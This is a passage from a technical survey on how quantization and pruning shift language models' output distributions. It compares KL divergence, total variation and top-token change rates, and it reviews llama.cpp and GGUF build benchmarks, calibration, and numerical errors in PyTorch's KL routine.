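(The paper defines Jensen–Shannon divergence in bits, with a maximum of 1. Some of its values are too small for the total variation beside them unless they are in nats, with a maximum of 0.69.)

On PIQA, Q4_0 and Q4_K gave Llama-3.1-8B nearly the same accuracy, but Q4_0 moved four times as much probability. Some of that movement may not affect the model's answers on the test. The researchers determined each answer by scoring the full text of the options, but they measured the distribution only at the first token after the prompt, over the whole vocabulary. Probability could move between two ways of starting a reply without making either option more likely.

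Llama-3.2-1B is the clearest example of answers staying the same while their probabilities change. None of its answers flipped, although 28% of the probability moved. But the model was also failing the test, since it answered "True" to every BoolQ question in every format, and its 62.2% accuracy is the share of questions for which "True" is correct. By contrast, a quarter of Mistral's answers flipped after only 3% of the probability had moved. Qamar and colleagues note that they measure how closely a compressed model follows the original, which doesn't establish whether it is well calibrated.

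### Who is affected?

A change in confidence that leaves the order of the options the same affects systems that use the model's probabilities, but not users who always take its top answer.

**Abstention.** Some systems decline to answer when the model is unsure or the question has no answer. Yang and colleagues tested this on SQuAD2, where the passage answers some questions but not others. Averaged over eight models, GPTQ versions fitted on Wikipedia text agreed with the original only 74% of the time on whether a question was answerable. Fitting them on mostly borderline questions raised this to 85% but worked less well for ordinary multiple-choice questions, so the best fitting sample depends on which behaviour the developer wants to keep.

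To save money, a router may try a small model first and pass the question to a larger one if the small model's confidence is low. If compressing the small model lowers its confidence, the larger model gets more questions and costs rise. If compression lowers its accuracy but not its confidence, more of its wrong answers reach the user.

When the probability of "Paris" falls from 0.92 to 0.85, as in the earlier example, sampling at a temperature of 1 picks another token 15% of the time instead of 8%.

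Compression can change the decisions of a classifier that uses a threshold, even when the most likely label stays the same. For example, a filter that blocks messages with a spam score above 0.7 will let one through if compression lowers its score from 0.72 to 0.68.

### Can a temperature repair the shift?

Temperature scaling divides all the logits by a number T before the softmax. A T above 1 lowers the model's confidence, and a T below 1 raises it. If each question in the example at the start of this section has two options, a confidence of 0.8 corresponds to a logit gap of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39, and 0.9 to a gap of 2.20. Dividing the logits by T = 0.63 widens the gap from 1.39 to 2.20, which brings ECE back to 0 and puts all 100 answers above the 0.85 cut-off again.

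This works because compression shifted every answer by the same amount. If it had lowered half of them to 0.7 and raised the other half to 0.95, no single temperature would bring both groups back to 0.9. In the diffusion study, the gaps shrank by different amounts at different confidence levels, so one temperature could not correct every probability. The study instead used the temperature that restored the rate at which the model accepted tokens.

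Temperature scaling can't undo a flip, because dividing all the logits by the same positive number leaves their order unchanged. With two options, it also keeps questions in the same order of confidence, so it can't make confidence a better guide to which answers are right. This seriously limits its use for models like the 4-bit Qwen3-0.6B, whose confidence had become nearly uninformative.

Improving calibration can also make a compressed model behave less like the original. When Yang and colleagues applied temperature scaling to their 4-bit models, accuracy and agreement with the original stayed the same, but the average Jensen–Shannon divergence from the original rose from 0.032 to 0.045. A more flexible correction raised accuracy from 68.3% to 70.3% but lowered agreement from 82.5% to 77.7%. If the original was overconfident, a developer has to choose between correcting the overconfidence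 and preserving the behaviour that existing thresholds depend on.

Another option is to reset the threshold using the compressed model's own scores. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) did this for three models at 16, 8 and 4 bits, with a target of at most 10% errors. All of them met the target on ARC Challenge, but the share of questions they answered was more sensitive to quantization. Resetting a threshold requires test questions that resemble those the system will face in use. *Calibration-Preserving Pruning* (2026) warns that a system that meets its overall target may still fail for a rare group of users or for cases where errors are especially serious.

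## How do KL divergence and total variation relate to changed outputs?

Under greedy decoding, a shift in the probabilities changes the text only if a different token becomes the most probable. Reports on compressed models rarely count these changes. They usually give a mean KL divergence and leave readers to judge whether it is large. Within one text, a simple rule relates KL divergence to the number of changed tokens, but the rule differs from text to text. Total variation is easier to interpret than KL divergence.

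Top-token changes, KL divergence and total variation all come from one measurement under teacher forcing. At each of T positions, the original gives a next-token distribution p_t and the compressed version gives q_t. Evaluators calculate KL divergence at each position with the formula given earlier, then average it over the text. They do the same with total variation, the share of probability that has moved:

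$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_t \frac{1}{2}\sum_v \big|p_t(v)-q_t(v)\big|$$

The top-token change rate is the share of positions at which p_t and q_t have different most probable tokens. Two invented cases with a vocabulary of three tokens show how the measures can disagree at a single position:

| Original | Compressed | Total variation | KL divergence | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.40, 0.10 | 0.40, 0.50, 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.022 | changes |
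| 0.98, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.88, 0.11, 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.081 | stays the same |

A tenth of the probability moves in both cases. KL divergence is nearly four times larger in the near-certain case, where greedy decoding still produces the same token. KL divergence depends on probability ratios, and the second token's probability rose elevenfold in that case.

KL divergence has two other awkward properties. It depends on which model comes first: swapping the two in the near-certain case raises it from 0.081 to 0.169. It also has no upper limit. If a token's probability falls from 0.01 to one in ten billion, that token alone contributes 0.18, although only 1% of the probability has moved. Total variation is the same in both directions and always lies between 0 and 1, which is why Qamar and colleagues prefer it. Pinsker's inequality connects the two measures at any position:

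$$\mathrm{TV} \le \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$$

In the near-tie, this limit is 0.106, close to the actual 0.10. In the near-certain case it is 0.20, twice the actual figure.

Total variation (TV) also determines how often two models can agree when they sample tokens at random. If their draws are linked so that they agree as often as possible, they pick the same token with probability 1 − TV. In *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026) call the average of this probability the expected acceptance rate, and treat a compressed model with a rate of 0.99 or more as practically indistinguishable from the original.

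In real models, too, much of the KL divergence occurs at positions where the top token doesn't change. *Precision on Demand* (Khan, L and Misri, 2026) compared simulated 4-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen3-0.6B at 36,724 positions in solutions to GSM8K problems. The 15% of positions with the narrowest margins accounted for 94% of the top-token changes but only 55% of the total KL divergence.

### Why changes grow with the square root of KL

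Felicio's study of how these measures are related is the most thorough, covering 19 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters and 802 altered copies of them. The copies were altered in nine ways: simple rounding, GPTQ, AWQ, three pruning methods, layer removal, key-value cache quantization and random noise added to the weights. The study used five sets of text: GSM8K, MMLU, a mix of GSM8K and MMLU questions translated into Portuguese, the models' own continuations of Wikipedia passages, and the passages' real continuations. Except for the real Wikipedia text, the original model first wrote the text by greedy decoding, and every altered copy then predicted it token by token. Felicio calls top-token changes "flips", but does not score the tokens as right or wrong.

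Within one model and text, the change rate grows roughly with the square root of KL divergence. The reason takes three steps:

1. Compression adds an error to each logit. The log-probability margin between the top two tokens shifts by the difference between their errors, so doubling the errors doubles the shift.
2. The top token changes if its margin shifts downward by more than the margin itself. Suppose 2% of positions have a margin below 0.1 nats and 4% have one below 0.2. If errors shift every margin by 0.1 nats, half of them downward, the top token changes at 1% of positions. If they shift every margin by 0.2 nats, it changes at 2%.
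3. KL divergence, as shown earlier, grows with the square of small errors, so doubling the errors quadruples it.

Doubling the errors therefore doubles the changes and quadruples KL divergence:

$$\text{change rate} \approx k\,\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

The earlier near-tie example, where much smaller errors made a swap only slightly less likely, concerned a single position. Over a whole text, smaller errors also leave fewer positions close enough to a tie for a swap to be a risk.

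Because of the square root, improvements in KL divergence overstate the improvements in greedy decoding. Google trained some of its Gemma 3 models to tolerate 4-bit rounding. Felicio found that this training reduced KL divergence to 29–57% of the level caused by ordinary rounding, but reduced top-token changes only to 55–77% of their level under ordinary rounding.

When Felicio fitted the exponent to the data, the average for each set of text ranged from 0.48 on real Wikipedia text to 0.53 on GSM8K. The exponent differed reliably from one half for 30 of the 52 combinations of model and text, partly because a third token sometimes overtakes the top two. The relation worked best for KL divergences between 0.001 and 0.25 nats, which covers most 4-bit versions. Above 1 nat, changes were about a fifth more frequent than the square root predicts. The relation failed with 2-bit weights because KL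 divergence reached 8 to 18 nats and nearly every top token changed.

At equal KL divergence, the kind of alteration made little difference to how many top tokens changed, and sophisticated quantization changed about as many as random noise. For a given model and text, each of the nine kinds stayed on average within 5.5% of a curve fitted to the other eight. Only layer removal clearly departed from the curve, with about 5% fewer changes than its KL divergence would suggest.

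### Why total variation is close to the change rate

Total variation needs no square root because, like the margin shifts, it grows in proportion to the errors. Across Felicio's 802 copies, the median ratio of the change rate to total variation was 1.05, and 95% of the ratios lay between 0.89 and 1.29. A total variation of 0.05 therefore usually means that about 5% of top tokens have changed. This estimate works only for averages over many positions. In the two invented cases, total variation was 0.10 at both positions, but the top token changed at only one of them.

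A case with only two competing tokens helps explain why the ratio is near one. If the leading token has probability p, a small shift in the log-probability margin changes p by about p(1 − p) times the size of the shift. This factor is one quarter at a tie and approaches zero as the model becomes certain. Integrated over all margins from zero upward, it equals exactly one half.

In the numerical example above, margins had a density of 0.2 per nat (2% of positions for every 0.1 nats). If that density holds over the range where the factor matters, a shift of 0.1 nats produces a mean total variation of 0.2 × 0.1 × ½ = 0.01, which equals the example's 1% change rate. In real text, wide margins are rarer than narrow ones, which raises the ratio of change rate to mean total variation. Tokens outside the top two also gain and lose probability, which lowers the ratio and largely cancels the first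 effect.

A separate result holds at every position, whatever the kind of compression. **If the top token changes, total variation at that position is at least half the original's probability margin.** To prove it, let A be the original's top token and B the compressed version's:

1. In the original, A leads B by at least the margin, because B is second at best.
2. In the compressed version, B has caught up with A or overtaken it. A's loss of probability and B's gain must therefore add up to at least the margin.
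3. Total variation equals all the probability lost by the tokens that fell. It also equals all the probability gained by the tokens that rose. Neither A's loss nor B's gain can be larger than that.
4. Twice the total variation is therefore at least as large as the margin.

In the near-certain case the margin is 0.97, so the top token can change only if total variation is at least 0.485, and a shift of 0.10 is too small to change it.

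The result also limits how many top tokens can change for a given mean total variation, but only loosely. If the mean is 0.01, at most 10% of positions can have a total variation of 0.1 or more, and only those can lose a top token with a margin of at least 0.2. If another 10% of positions have smaller margins, up to 20% of top tokens could change, whereas the usual ratio would give about 1%. Felicio checked 2.76 million top-token changes and found no exception to the result, but the altered copies typically had only 16% as many changes as the limit allowed. Total variation and the change rate tend to be nearly equal in real models, but the result doesn't guarantee this.

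Large total variation doesn't imply many flips, as the earlier benchmark results showed. Qamar and colleagues prove that grouping several tokens into one answer can't increase total variation, since gains and losses within a group cancel. For example, if compression moves a probability of 0.30 from "Yes" to "yes", total variation is 0.30 over tokens but zero over answers.

### Why KL figures from different texts can't be compared

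The factor k in the square-root rule varies a lot between texts. In Felicio's data, its median was 0.22 on GSM8K and 0.46 on real Wikipedia text. A KL divergence of 0.01 therefore means about 2.2% of top tokens have changed on GSM8K and 4.6% on Wikipedia text.

Other measurements fit these values quite well. The llama.cpp figures for Llama 3 8B on Wikipedia text, given earlier, imply a k of 0.46 at Q4_K_M and 0.43 at Q2_K. Khan and colleagues found a mean KL divergence of 0.0203 and changes at 3.79% of positions on GSM8K, which implies a k of 0.27.

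Much of the variation arises because evaluators average KL divergence over all positions before anyone takes the square root. Consider two texts of 100 tokens, each with a mean KL divergence of 0.01:

| | KL evenly spread | KL all on one token |
|---|---|---|
| KL at each position | 0.01 at all 100 | 1 at one, 0 at 99 |
| Square root of the mean KL | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Mean of the square roots | 0.1 | 0.01 |
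| Likely top-token changes | about 5 | at most 1 |

The estimate of five uses Felicio's typical figure of about half a change per unit of square-root KL at each position. Both texts have the same mean divergence, but in the text where it is concentrated, 99 positions have no difference that could change a token.

Felicio measured this concentration by dividing the mean of the square roots by the square root of the mean. This ratio is 1 when KL divergence is evenly spread and 0.1 for the concentrated text in the table. It was 0.38 on GSM8K, because most steps of a calculation are nearly certain and most of the divergence occurs at a few positions. It was 0.75 on real Wikipedia text. Differences in concentration accounted for about 70% of the variation in k.

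KL divergence is also concentrated at certain words in the hesitation of quantized reasoning models described earlier. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* measured the highest average KL divergence where the quantized model chose words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively".

Felicio tested how often this misleads a reader by comparing pairs of altered copies whose change rates differed by at least 10%. The table shows how often each measure was lower for the copy with more changes.

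| Pairs compared | KL divergence | Total variation |
|---|---|---|
| Same model, same text | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Same model, different texts | 8.1% | 0.7% |
| Different models and texts | 10.8% | 1.3% |

When compressed versions of the same model are compared on the same text, KL divergence almost always ranks them correctly by how much their outputs change. This is consistent with Dutta and colleagues' finding of a rank correlation of 0.981 between KL divergence and flips on MMLU. When the figures come from different reports, the ranking is still right about nine times in ten, but a small difference means little. Taking the square root of the KL divergence at each position before averaging would avoid most of these ranking errors, though reports rarely give that figure.

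Studies can also report KL divergence in different units. Kishino and colleagues use bits per byte, and caution that their figures depend on the set of texts. At roughly four bytes per token, their suspiciously large median for 8-bit quantization is about 1.2 nats per token. Felicio's median for 8-bit rounding was 0.0009, and the choice of text can't explain such a large gap.

### Two tests with predictions made in advance

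Felicio did most of the analysis after seeing the data. To guard against patterns found by chance, Felicio wrote down five predictions before generating new text, Python solutions to 256 programming tasks. The test used eight models from the main study, each with twelve compressed copies.

| Prediction | Models that passed |
|---|---|
| Changes grow with KL to a power between 0.459 and 0.578 | 8 of 8 |
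| Median ratio of changes to total variation is between 0.76 and 1.29 | 8 of 8 |
| Every kind of compression is within 5.5% of the shared KL curve | 0 of 8 |
| Ratio of total variation to square-root KL, taken position by position, is between 0.44 and 0.51 | 4 of 8 |
| Concentration of KL predicts k to within 15% | 3 of 8 |

The allowed range for total variation was wide, but all the ratios fell between 0.98 and 1.05. The predictions about KL divergence did much worse. One failed for every model, but it was stricter than the original finding, and only 38% of the combinations in the main study would have passed it. Even so, some kinds of compression were up to 43% away from the shared curve. Pruning half the weights spread the divergence over more tokens than other methods did, so it caused more changes than expected from its KL divergence. In an unplanned comparison by Felicio, the typical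 deviation was 7.5% with KL divergence and 2.7% with total variation.

The other test used three new models and four sets of text, with both simulated compression and files and software that people use. The exponent stayed within its range in all 12 combinations of model and text. The ratio of changes to total variation stayed between 0.89 and 1.29 for 37 of the 38 real compressed versions, and the exception was an 8-bit version of Mistral-Nemo on code.

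Code also caused most of the other failures. Felicio had predicted a median ratio of at least 0.99, but it was 0.91 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.987 for Granite-3.3-8B. Individual copies of Mistral-Nemo also varied more than predicted on both code and Wikipedia text. When Felicio used one set of text to predict the changes on another, the typical error was 10–16% with total variation and 34–53% with KL divergence. Felicio had set a limit of 10%, and the error with total variation exceeded it for Mistral-Nemo. The FP8 format remains untested because most of its runs produced invalid numbers.

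### What happens when the models write freely

Under teacher forcing, a changed token has no consequences, because both models go on to read the same next token. In free generation, a compressed model has to continue from its own choice. If each token has an independent chance r of changing, a greedy reply of n tokens stays identical with probability

$$(1-r)^n$$

If compression changes the token at 2% of positions, a 200-token reply has about a 1.8% chance (0.98²⁰⁰) of staying the same. Half of all replies would diverge by the 35th token.

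Teacher forcing can still locate the first difference exactly. In *Divergent Token Metrics*, Deiseroth, Meuer and colleagues (2023) have the original model write a greedy reply, then run the compressed model over it once. The first position where the compressed model's top token differs is the "first divergent token". Its own greedy reply would match the original's up to that position and differ there. If there is no such position, the replies are identical. Later disagreements show how often someone would have to correct the compressed model to keep it on the original's text, but not what it would write on its own.

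8-bit quantization with bitsandbytes raised Llama-2-7B's perplexity on Wikipedia text by only 0.6%, but the model's continuations diverged from the original's after 36 tokens on average. 4-bit GPTQ raised perplexity by 3.5%, and the continuations diverged after 11 tokens on average. Deiseroth and colleagues also compared two versions of the model, each with 150 components rounded to 8 bits. Their perplexities were almost identical, at 5.489 and 5.490, but one version diverged after 72 tokens and the other after 54.

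They also prove an extreme case of the earlier point about near-ties. If the top two tokens are almost tied at every position, a tiny change in their probabilities can swap them all while barely changing perplexity on a fixed text. Perplexity on the original model's greedy replies is more informative. Any token that the compressed model gives more than half the probability must be its top choice, so a changed token has a probability of at most half, and a negative log-probability of at least ln 2, or 0.69. If the compressed model's perplexity on those replies is 1.05, at most about 7% of the tokens can have changed.

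The 1.8% figure assumes that changes are independent and equally likely everywhere, but in practice they cluster. Suppose half of all replies have a change rate of 0.5% per token and the other half 3.5%. The average is still 2%, but about 37% of the replies in the more stable half stay identical over 200 tokens, compared with almost none in the other half. Overall, 18% stay identical, ten times the original figure.

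Helcig and colleagues compared Qwen3-8B with a version that used 5.7 bits per weight. Across 15 replies, the top token differed at 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9%. A cookie recipe had one change in 268 tokens, while an explanation of mRNA vaccines had 20 in 512, a wider spread than chance would normally produce. They had built this version to have an expected acceptance rate of 99%, which corresponds to a total variation of about 0.01. The change rate was higher than that, and total variation measured on one text may not hold for another.

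Changes can also cluster within a reply. Felicio studied this in speculative decoding, where a draft model that needs less compute proposes several tokens at a time and the original model keeps those before the first disagreement. For all 43 pairs of models, a calculation that treated disagreements as independent overestimated the share of proposals that the original kept, by just over 2 percentage points on average. Where disagreements are close together, the original rejects one proposal after another, so the draft model has to make more attempts in the passages where it does worst.

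The beginning of a reply may be especially unstable. If changes occurred independently at the 3.79% rate that Khan and colleagues measured, half of the replies would reach about the 18th token before diverging. In free generation, the median reply diverged after about two tokens. Near-ties are common at the start, possibly because there are often several reasonable ways to begin a reply.

A small difference can grow after that point. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, Du, Khan and colleagues (2026) studied 59 pairs of replies that diverged when the same uncompressed model ran in two different 16-bit formats. In 24 pairs, the replies differed in length, in one case by 236 tokens.

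A different reply isn't necessarily worse. In Khan and colleagues' experiment, one pair of replies diverged where the 8-bit version began bold text and the 4-bit version wrote "melts". Although most replies diverged almost at once, accuracy on 150 problems fell only from 64.0% to 55.3%, which was not quite statistically significant at the 5% level (p = 0.053).

*"Give Me BF16 or Give Me Death"?* (2024) used two similarity scores, each from 0 to 1, to compare greedy replies from original and quantized models. For models with 70 and 405 billion parameters, the replies scored 0.56 for shared wording and 0.96 for similar meaning. For 8-billion-parameter models, they scored 0.46 and 0.95.

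High scores for meaning suggest that the general content of the replies is preserved, but they may not reflect a wrong date or number. In an example from Deiseroth and colleagues, Llama-2-7B and its 8-bit version continued a passage about a church in Galveston, Texas, and their continuations differed from the first token. The original model wrote that the church was built in the Gothic Revival style, while the 8-bit version wrote that it originally stood on another street and moved to its present site in 1892.

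## Do published KL figures show which compressed version is best?

After a company releases an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download, other people soon publish compressed GGUF files of it, called builds or "quants". *Qwen 3.6 27B GGUF Quality Benchmark* (oobabooga, 2026) compares 87 builds of Qwen3.6-27B from seven uploaders. Many users choose a build by its file size and three figures: KL divergence from the original model, the rise in perplexity, and top-token agreement. These figures reveal badly damaged builds and show which build stays closest to the original on a given text, but they are a poor guide to which of several good builds will score best on benchmarks.

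KL divergence is popular partly because it is quick to measure. *Measuring Model Quantisation Quality with KL Divergence* (2026) reports that measuring six builds of a 27-billion-parameter model took 5–10 minutes. Benchmarks take far longer because the model has to write out its answers. In The Kaitchup's *Lessons from GGUF Evaluations*, testing each build of two much larger models on 750 questions took 10–20 hours. Publishers also race to release their builds first, so they have little reason to run such tests beforehand.

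*Why Maybe We're Measuring LLM Compression Wrong* (2025), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, recommends KL divergence as the "ground-truth metric" for quantization error. The recommendation is based on Dutta and colleagues' finding that KL divergence is closely correlated with flips.

### How llama.cpp measures a build

The measuring tool in llama.cpp first runs the original model over a text, normally the test portion of a Wikipedia collection called WikiText-2, and saves the logits at every scored position. The saved file takes up 11 GiB for Llama 2 and 37 GiB for Llama 3, which has a larger vocabulary. The tool then runs the compressed version over the same text and compares its predictions with the original's. The table explains the main figures the tool prints and gives the results for two models at Q4_K_M.

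| Printed figure | Meaning | Llama 2 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPL ratio | The build's perplexity divided by the original's | 1.014 | 1.028 |
| PPL correlation | How closely the two models' log-probabilities for the actual tokens rise and fall together | 99.71% | 99.34% |
| Mean KLD | KL divergence, averaged over positions | 0.0127 | 0.0313 |
| Mean Δp | Average change in the actual token's probability | −0.42 points | −0.60 points |
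| RMS Δp | Typical size of that change, ignoring its direction | 3.25 points | 5.52 points |
| Same top p | Top-token agreement | 94.7% | 91.9% |

The same format caused two and a half times as much KL divergence in the newer model, so the format alone doesn't determine how much there will be.

The perplexity ratio and mean Δp show whether a compressed build predicts the text better or worse than the original, while KL divergence and top-token agreement show only how much the two models' predictions differ. In llama.cpp's results for Llama 3 8B, a Q4_0 build and one of the Q3_K_L builds had nearly the same KL divergence, at 0.072 and 0.073. But the probability of the actual next token fell by an average of 1.59 percentage points in the Q4_0 build and 0.94 in the Q3_K_L build.

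The tool also prints a margin of error, such as 0.0313 ± 0.0002 for the mean KL in the table. This margin covers only the chance variation between tokens in one text, not the larger changes that a different text or set-up could cause.

For very mild compression, the saved file can distort the result because the tool stores the logits in 16 bits. When the llama.cpp developers compared the FP16 Llama 3 8B with its own saved logits, they got a KL divergence of 0.00055 instead of zero. The figure for Q8_0 was 0.00136, so the storage error may account for a good part of it. The storage error isn't always this large. In a run with a different revision of the program, the KL divergence between the BF16 and FP16 versions of the same model was only 0.000025.

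### How publishers report the figures

Unsloth, a company that publishes many popular builds, uses KL divergence to design and promote them. In its documentation, it calls KL divergence "one of the gold standards" for reporting quantization error and says that using perplexity is incorrect. But in 2025 it wrote that both measures were "not ideal at all for accuracy testing". These statements are compatible if KL divergence measures closeness to the original model and benchmarks measure ability, but readers of a guide that ranks builds by KL can easily confuse the two.

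Unsloth's *Qwen3.5 GGUF Benchmarks* (2026) compares its own builds of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with those of four other publishers. It gives most prominence to the 99.9th percentile of KL divergence, the value that only one position in a thousand exceeds. Some of its results show how much the choice of measure matters:

| Publisher and build | Size (GB) | Perplexity | Mean KL | 99.9th percentile of KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
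| Unsloth MXFP4_MOE | 18.17 | 6.600 | 0.0272 | 0.779 |
| Unsloth Q4_K_M | 18.49 | 6.605 | 0.0192 | 0.548 |
| bartowski Q3_K_M | 14.95 | 6.772 | 0.0585 | 1.778 |
| bartowski Q3_K_XL | 15.97 | 6.825 | 0.0627 | 1.752 |
| AesSedai Q5_K_M | 24.45 | 6.536 | 0.0058 | 0.210 |
| Unsloth Q6_K_S | 26.56 | 6.546 | 0.0065 | 0.223 |

Unsloth's MXFP4 build has slightly better perplexity than its Q4_K_M build but 42% higher KL divergence. Of bartowski's two builds, Q3_K_M has the lower mean KL divergence, but Q3_K_XL has the lower 99.9th percentile. AesSedai's Q5_K_M beats Unsloth's larger Q6_K_S on all three measures, although Unsloth describes its builds as the state of the art at nearly all sizes. Several of the Unsloth files compared appear, from their sizes, to be ones the company replaced in March 2026, so their figures may not describe the files users now download.

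Other publishers report different measures. The model card *Qwen3.5 35B A3B GGUF* (2026) lists perplexity and KL divergence with margins of error, while *Qwen3.5 35B A3B APEX GGUF* claims better benchmark accuracy than Unsloth's builds at half the size. Figures from separate pages can also mislead when combined. The first card gives its 8-bit Q8_0 build a KL divergence of 0.0045, while Unsloth's page gives 0.0041 for a much smaller 6-bit build. It is more likely that the two publishers measured differently than that the 6-bit build is more faithful than the 8-bit one.

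More recently, Unsloth has emphasized "top-1 accuracy", which measures how often a build's top token matches the original's, not how often its answers are correct. Unsloth concedes that this covers only one prediction at a time, and has added a test in which a build uses greedy decoding to write a 32-token reply to each of 300 prompts. One heavily compressed build that agreed with the original on 77% of single tokens scored only 8% on this test, and Unsloth advises against using such builds to call software tools. If the 8% is the share of replies in which all 32 tokens match, it is far higher than the roughly 0.02% (0.77³²) expected if each token matched independently.

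### What changes the figure when the file stays the same?

KL divergence depends on the text used to measure it, as the comparison of GSM8K and Wikipedia showed. localbench's *GGUF Quantization Quality Benchmark* uses about 250,000 tokens of chats, code, tool calls, scientific questions, long documents and text in non-Latin scripts. According to localbench, its figures are higher than the 0.01–0.03 often seen for Q4_K_M because most other tests use short stretches of Wikipedia.

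Context length can also matter. *Measuring Model Quantisation Quality with KL Divergence* compared six versions of Qwen3.6-27B in MLX, Apple's counterpart to GGUF, using a short and a long test mode. Both modes ranked the versions in broadly the same order, but the short mode gave noisier results for versions that were close together. The average KL figures from the two modes aren't directly comparable.

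A build can also do better on text that resembles its calibration data. Many publishers use an importance matrix, a record of which weights matter most on a sample of text, to decide which weights to round most carefully. Unsloth argues that if the sample comes from Wikipedia, the build will look better on the usual Wikipedia test than it would in a chat. Unsloth has an interest in this argument because it calibrates on chats and tool calls, and it uses the argument to explain why its builds sometimes have higher perplexity than its rivals' builds.

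llama.cpp's results allow a partial check. An importance matrix made from 10 million tokens of WikiText lowered the KL divergence of Llama 3 8B at Q2_K from 0.445 to 0.332. One made from only 1,000 tokens lowered it to 0.337. That suggests that most of the gain doesn't depend on learning Wikipedia in detail. But the developers also tested these builds on WikiText, so the results don't show how much of the gain would carry over to code or conversation.

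To save space, some tools compare only the most probable tokens. *Displacement Is Not Direction* (Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that stores the top 60 tokens in 480 bytes per position, compared with about 485 kilobytes for the full vocabulary of 248,320 tokens. If a token on the original's list is missing from the build's list, the method has to assume the build's log-probability for it, and uses −10. Suppose the original gives such a token a probability of 0.02 and the build actually gives it 0.001. The token's true contribution to KL divergence is 0.060, but the assumed value makes it 0.122.

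localbench uses the top 40 tokens and a different assumed value, so its figures aren't interchangeable with those. The effect can be tiny if the tool instead adds up the probability of all the omitted tokens and treats them as one. Felicio did this with the top 64 tokens, and the full vocabulary typically gave a KL divergence only 0.3% higher.

KL figures also depend on the reference model. If a tester compares a build with an 8-bit version instead of the original model, the figure won't reflect errors the two share, which can make the build look closer to the original than it is.

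### Rounding errors in the calculation

KL divergence is hard to compute accurately when two models are very similar, because large positive and negative terms nearly cancel. Suppose the original model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.50 each, and the compressed version gives them 0.51 and 0.49. The two terms are −0.0099 and +0.0101, and their sum is 0.0002. A 1% error in either term changes the sum by about half, and a 3% error can make it negative, which is impossible for a true KL divergence.

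*The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* measured this problem in PyTorch, the software library that most AI researchers use. The paper used PyTorch's standard routine, F.kl_div, with 16-bit numbers to compare Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with two 8-bit versions on 16,384 tokens of WikiText-2. For the GPTQ version, the routine understated the mean KL divergence by 19.0% and gave negative values for 30.2% of the tokens. For the version made by simple rounding, the figures were 4.4% and 12.3%.

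The routine returned exactly zero for both versions under one common setting, which averages over every token in the vocabulary as well as every position. The result was too small for the 16-bit format to represent.

Fixing the routine alone didn't help much. The fixed routine overstated the two figures by 16.5% and 4.4%, because the software rounded the probabilities before passing them to it. Calculating KL divergence directly from the logits removed the error. Replacing negative values with zero, the usual advice, hides the sign of the error but leaves many wrong positive values uncorrected.

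The tests didn't cover llama.cpp, which has its own code, but its documentation lists some slightly negative KL values for individual tokens, down to −0.00006, in its comparison of BF16 and FP16. Errors this small hardly matter for a 4-bit build with a KL divergence of 0.03, but they are a reason not to rank 8-bit builds by small differences.

### Does a lower KL mean a higher score?

Nikolić and colleagues tested whether KL divergence predicts benchmark scores, using 28 public builds of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model. They measured KL divergence on WikiText and averaged each build's scores on several tests, including coding, mathematics, instruction following and tool calling. The researchers work at ByteShape, which published some of the builds in both groups.

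Across all the builds, a lower KL divergence usually went with a higher score. The rank correlation was −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral, where −1 would mean that the build with the lower KL always scored higher. Six of Unsloth's Devstral builds show where this relation comes from:

| Build | Bits per weight | KL divergence | Average score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q8_0 | 8.50 | 0.0008 | 69.6 |
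| Q4_K_M | 4.86 | 0.022 | 69.6 |
| Q3_K_M | 3.89 | 0.068 | 68.3 |
| Q2_K | 3.01 | 0.294 | 63.1 |
| UD-IQ2_XXS | 2.29 | 1.280 | 34.8 |
| UD-IQ1_S | 1.88 | 3.520 | 8.9 |

KL divergence is 28 times as high for Q4_K_M as for Q8_0, yet their scores are the same. Below about 3 bits per weight, the score collapses and KL divergence rises steeply.

Nikolić and colleagues then looked only at the builds closest to the originals, which users would be most likely to consider. Among the 17 Qwen builds with a KL divergence of up to 0.064, the correlation was 0.00. Among the 16 Devstral builds up to 0.027, it was −0.24, which chance could easily produce. They repeated the analysis with 14 variants of the measure, including the median and upper percentiles of KL divergence, perplexity, top-token agreement, longer contexts, chat text and truncated lists of tokens. No correlation among the close builds exceeded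 0.25 in either direction.

The cut-offs are open to objection because Nikolić and colleagues set them at the point where the correlation stopped being statistically significant. To check, they selected builds by score instead, keeping those with at least 99% of the original's score. The correlations were again weak, at −0.07 and −0.23. This check has a similar drawback, because builds with nearly equal scores leave little variation for any measure to predict. When they lowered the threshold to 97.5%, the correlations were clear again, at −0.55 and −0.47.

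The groups were also small. For the 17 Qwen builds, the 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.53 to +0.54, so a moderately useful relation could have gone undetected. The correlation of zero depends heavily on two ByteShape builds with fairly high KL divergence and good scores. Without them, the correlation calculated from the published list is about −0.28, similar to that for Devstral, which has no ByteShape builds among its close builds.

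ByteShape has a commercial reason to welcome the result, because its 4.15-bit Qwen build scored highest of all 28 builds despite having about 50% more KL divergence than an Unsloth build of the same size. But the researchers published the KL divergence and score of every build, so others can check the analysis.

Noise in the scores could also explain much of the missing correlation. Unsloth and bartowski both published a Q6_K build of Devstral with the same size and the same KL divergence of 0.0027. One scored 71.1% and the other 69.7%. That 1.4-point gap is two-thirds of the full range among the 16 close builds. If two files this similar can differ that much, the benchmark average can't reliably rank the close builds either, and we shouldn't expect any quick measure to predict its ranking.

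### How many answers change, and in which direction

Nikolić and colleagues explain their result by separating how many answers change from whether the changes are improvements. If the build gains G right answers and loses L on a test of N questions, its score differs from the original's by (G − L)/N, as shown earlier.

Let V = G + L be the number of flips and f = G/V the share of them that are improvements. Then G = fV and L = (1 − f)V, so G − L = V(2f − 1), and

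$$\text{score}_{\text{build}} = \text{score}_{\text{original}} + \frac{V\,(2f-1)}{N}$$

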